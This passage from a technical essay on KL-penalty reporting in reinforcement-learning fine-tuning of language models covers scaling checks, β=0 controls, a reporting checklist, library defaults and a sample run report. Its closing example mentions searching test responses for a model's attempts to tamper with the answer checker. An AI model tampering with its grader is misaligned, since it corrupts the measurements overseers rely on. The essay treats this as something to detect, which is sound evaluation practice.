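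*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* suggests mean reward minus β times achieved KL as a companion measure. When β, the reward and the reference are fixed, higher values mean a run is closer to the tilted optimum. At β = 0.05, a run with a mean reward of 0.80 at 6 nats scores 0.50, while a run with a mean reward of 0.70 at 3 nats scores 0.55. Dividing the difference in scores by β shows that the second run is 1 nat closer to the optimum, despite its lower reward.

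### Scaling the reward and setting β to zero

An easier check is to multiply both the reward and β by ten and train again with the same seed. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that this scaling leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the trained policy differs from the original by more than runs with different seeds usually do, something outside the derivation is affecting the result. GRPO would fail this check by design because its normalisation cancels the factor of ten in the reward but not in the KL penalty. With plain SGD, the updates would be ten times larger. An unscaled entropy bonus would have a tenth of its original relative weight.

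A run with β = 0 shows whether the penalty had any effect. If its achieved KL and evaluation scores match those of the penalised run, the penalty made no measurable difference, whatever the value of β. Shah and colleagues used this control for k1 in the loss, but they describe the Qwen run at β = 0.1 as stable in the text and unstable in a figure caption.

Both checks require knowing how much results vary by chance. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical runs of an eight-billion-parameter software agent. Average scores differed by about 1.6 points on familiar kinds of task and 2.0 on others, and most of the variation on individual benchmarks came from the evaluation rather than training. In that setting, a two-point gap between β = 0.05 and β = 0 would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference.

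### What a report needs

*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that reinforcement learning has no agreed standard for describing how results depend on settings. It proposes one, and its tests on variants of PPO contradict the common view that normalisation makes algorithms easier to tune. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats an algorithm with a free setting as only partially specified, so each value of that setting makes a different, fully specified algorithm. It recommends plotting performance over a wide range of values, because a narrow sweep can miss the best one, and too few values can make an algorithm look more sensitive than it is. A sweep of β should also cover several learning rates.

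The following items would let a reader work out what a KL weight did:

| Item | What to state | Failure it would expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | The full formula, with any entropy bonus | Readers treating DPO's β as a penalty on KL |
| KL direction | KL(π, ρ) or KL(ρ, π), written out | A penalty that barely resists strange new responses |
| Estimator and placement | k1, k2 or k3, in the reward or the loss, and any importance weight | A penalty whose gradient is zero or has the wrong sign |
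| Averaging | Over tokens or over responses | Long responses dominating the update |
| Reward scale | Range, spread and any normalisation | An effective weight that differs between prompts |
| Reference | Which model, and when it was reset | A logged KL that restarts from zero |
| Optimiser and learning rate | Both, with any schedule | β acting as a step size |
| Training length | Steps, and updates per batch | A run that stopped far from its optimum, or stale samples |
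| Clip range | Both limits, for tokens or whole responses | A loss of variety wrongly blamed on β |
| Seeds | The number, with each result | A chance difference presented as an effect of β |
| Achieved KL | Nats per response, with the spread across prompts | A penalty that did not hold, or drift on a few prompts |

The spread of KL across prompts matters because an average can hide differences between them. Average scores can hide differences in the same way. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five models on mathematics problems of five difficulty levels. The models' average scores were almost identical, although those trained on easy problems did much worse on hard ones.

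Developers should also keep the raw KL values. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* has only smoothed KL values for its β sweep. Some are negative, which a true KL cannot be, and the final checkpoints have no KL values. The paper therefore warns that its plot can't establish a precise trade-off between quality and KL, or a safe level of drift.

Some published recipes leave out much more. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compiled the settings of released reasoning models from papers, blogs and training scripts, and had to infer one model's training length of about 210 steps. Accounts can also conflict on whether a model was trained with a KL penalty. Lambert's lecture describes the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 as having no KL penalty, while the study of gradient regularisation discussed earlier lists K2 among the models that kept one.

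*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) shows that a fuller account can fit in one table. The table lists the library versions, the number of steps (300), the responses per step (64), the learning rate, the clip range, the KL coefficient (0), how the loss was averaged, the optimiser's constants, and the rule that responses cut off at the length limit got zero reward but stayed in the loss.

### The same recipe in different libraries

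Copying every number from a configuration file may not reproduce a run. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) reports that the same recipe gives different results in TRL, veRL and Open-R1 because these libraries average the loss differently by default. Verma doesn't say how large the differences are.

The default averaging method could matter when responses differ in length. If a batch contains one response of 100 tokens and one of 900, averaging over all tokens gives the longer response 90% of the weight, while averaging within each response and then across responses gives it 50%. When the KL penalty is in the loss, the averaging method also affects which responses the penalty mostly acts on.

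Other problems that Verma describes change the KL value or the clipping directly:

- In veRL, when a response never produced its end marker, the code counted the padding after it as real text. The padding then affected the KL, the reward normalisation and the loss, with no error message.
- Computing KL with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers changed whether a model passed a test. Small KL values are sensitive to rounding.
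- A compressed copy of a model, used to generate training responses faster, gave one token a probability about 800 times different from the uncompressed model's. Of the probability ratios, 18.6% were outside the clip range because of compression alone.
- A clip range of 0.2 is normal for GRPO, but GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses, needs about 0.0003. Using GRPO's value there made the training loss invalid at the first step.

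Verma's remedy is to attach a manifest file to every model and every reported score. It records the KL estimator, its placement and coefficient, the averaging mode, software versions and seeds. He ties each field to a failure that recording it would have caught. His example manifest has no field for achieved KL, but a separate release check blocks a model if its KL exceeds a ceiling based on earlier stable runs of the same kind.

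His advice on β itself needs more caution. He recommends putting k1 in the reward for GRPO, but the collapses in Yao and colleagues' experiments suggest that this can fail when the code then divides rewards by their standard deviation. He also gives 0.001 as a minimum for β, whereas the TMax recipe ended up at zero. Both may be right for their own tasks, as we would expect if β is treated as a tuning parameter.

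Libraries also differ in how they handle failures. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models. None reported the number of failed or skipped attempts alongside its headline score. If the code that computes a reward crashes, the Verifiers library records a reward of zero, while TRL marks the reward as missing before it normalises the group. Verifiers would therefore treat a group with seven correct answers and one crash as seven successes and one failure, and the model would learn from a software error. Masters and colleagues propose publishing the full record of each attempt with the rules used to score it, so that others can recompute the results.

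### Comparing methods at equal KL

The same β often restrains two methods by different amounts, so it is better to compare them at equal KL. This can be done by saving checkpoints during training and measuring each one's KL and score. Suppose method A finishes with a score of 62% at a KL of 12 nats, and method B finishes with 58% at 4 nats. If A scored only 55% when its KL was 4 nats, then B did better at equal KL, even though A's final score is higher.

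This kind of comparison can also settle disagreements about what a penalty does. Lambert writes in his book chapter *Over Optimization* that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL. Gao and colleagues compared runs at equal KL and found that a higher penalty did not improve gold reward. They tested only one setup, so Lambert's claim could hold in others, but it needs evidence from runs compared at equal KL.

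Comparing methods at equal KL can mislead when they normally reach very different KLs. Lambert notes that PPO moves much further in KL than best-of-N sampling does. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL of at most about 5.9 nats, and a PPO run may still be in its early stages at that point. Comparing the two methods there shows which one improves more for the same KL, but not which gives the better model at the settings people would use. A change in style can also raise KL without affecting quality or safety, so two models at 5 nats may have changed in different ways.

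The two KL values must also have the same direction, reference model, prompts, sampling temperature and units. This is becoming less safe to assume. Lambert describes recipes for agents shifting from penalising drift from the original model to limiting drift from the copy that generates the training responses. A small KL from that copy does not show how far the model has drifted from the original.

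Verma gives an example in which KL did not reveal a serious loss of ability. He compared attention patterns, which control how a model combines information from different tokens, before and after training two 14-billion-parameter models. The KL between patterns was about twice as large for one model as for the other, but that model's accuracy on competition problems fell by 23.6 percentage points, while the other's hardly changed. This was not the KL between response distributions, and the two models also differed in how much of the network could change during training, but the result is still a good reason to test abilities directly.

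### A model report

A useful report can be short. This one describes an imaginary run:

> Training maximised E[r] − β KL(π, ρ) with β = 0.05, using RLOO for 400 steps. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no division by the standard deviation. The code subtracted the k1 estimate, summed over each response's tokens, from the reward, and averaged the loss over responses. The reference was the starting model, with no resets. The optimiser was AdamW at a learning rate of 0.000001, with one update per batch and no clipping. Tests used 500 new prompts, with 64 responses to each at temperature 1. The average KL(π, ρ) was 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 nats per response for the three seeds. Across prompts, the median KL was 0.9 nats, the 95th percentile 3.5 and the maximum 9.0. A run with β = 0 averaged 1.5 nats. The median slope of log-ratio against reward was 4, which gives an effective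 KL weight of 0.25.

A reader can learn more from this than from β = 0.05 alone. The penalty reduced drift only modestly, from 1.5 nats to about 1.2. The effective weight was five times the written one, so the run stopped well short of its theoretical optimum. With rewards of 0 and 1, a tilt with a slope of 4 can produce at most about 1.7 nats of KL, so on the prompts with much larger KL, either the slope was steeper or the model had changed in ways unrelated to the reward.

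A developer might summarise the same run by writing, "A KL penalty of 0.05 keeps the model close to its safe starting point." That sentence assumes that the penalty worked, that closeness prevents harm and that the starting model was safe. Suppose the developer had also searched every test response for attempts to tamper with the answer checker, and found none. A sentence that claims only what the tests measured would be:

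> On 500 test prompts, the trained models' KL divergence from the starting model averaged 1.2 nats per response, with a maximum of 9.0 on one prompt. The search found no tampering in 32,000 responses per seed. If it misses no cases, the average rate of tampering on these prompts is probably below 1 in 10,000.
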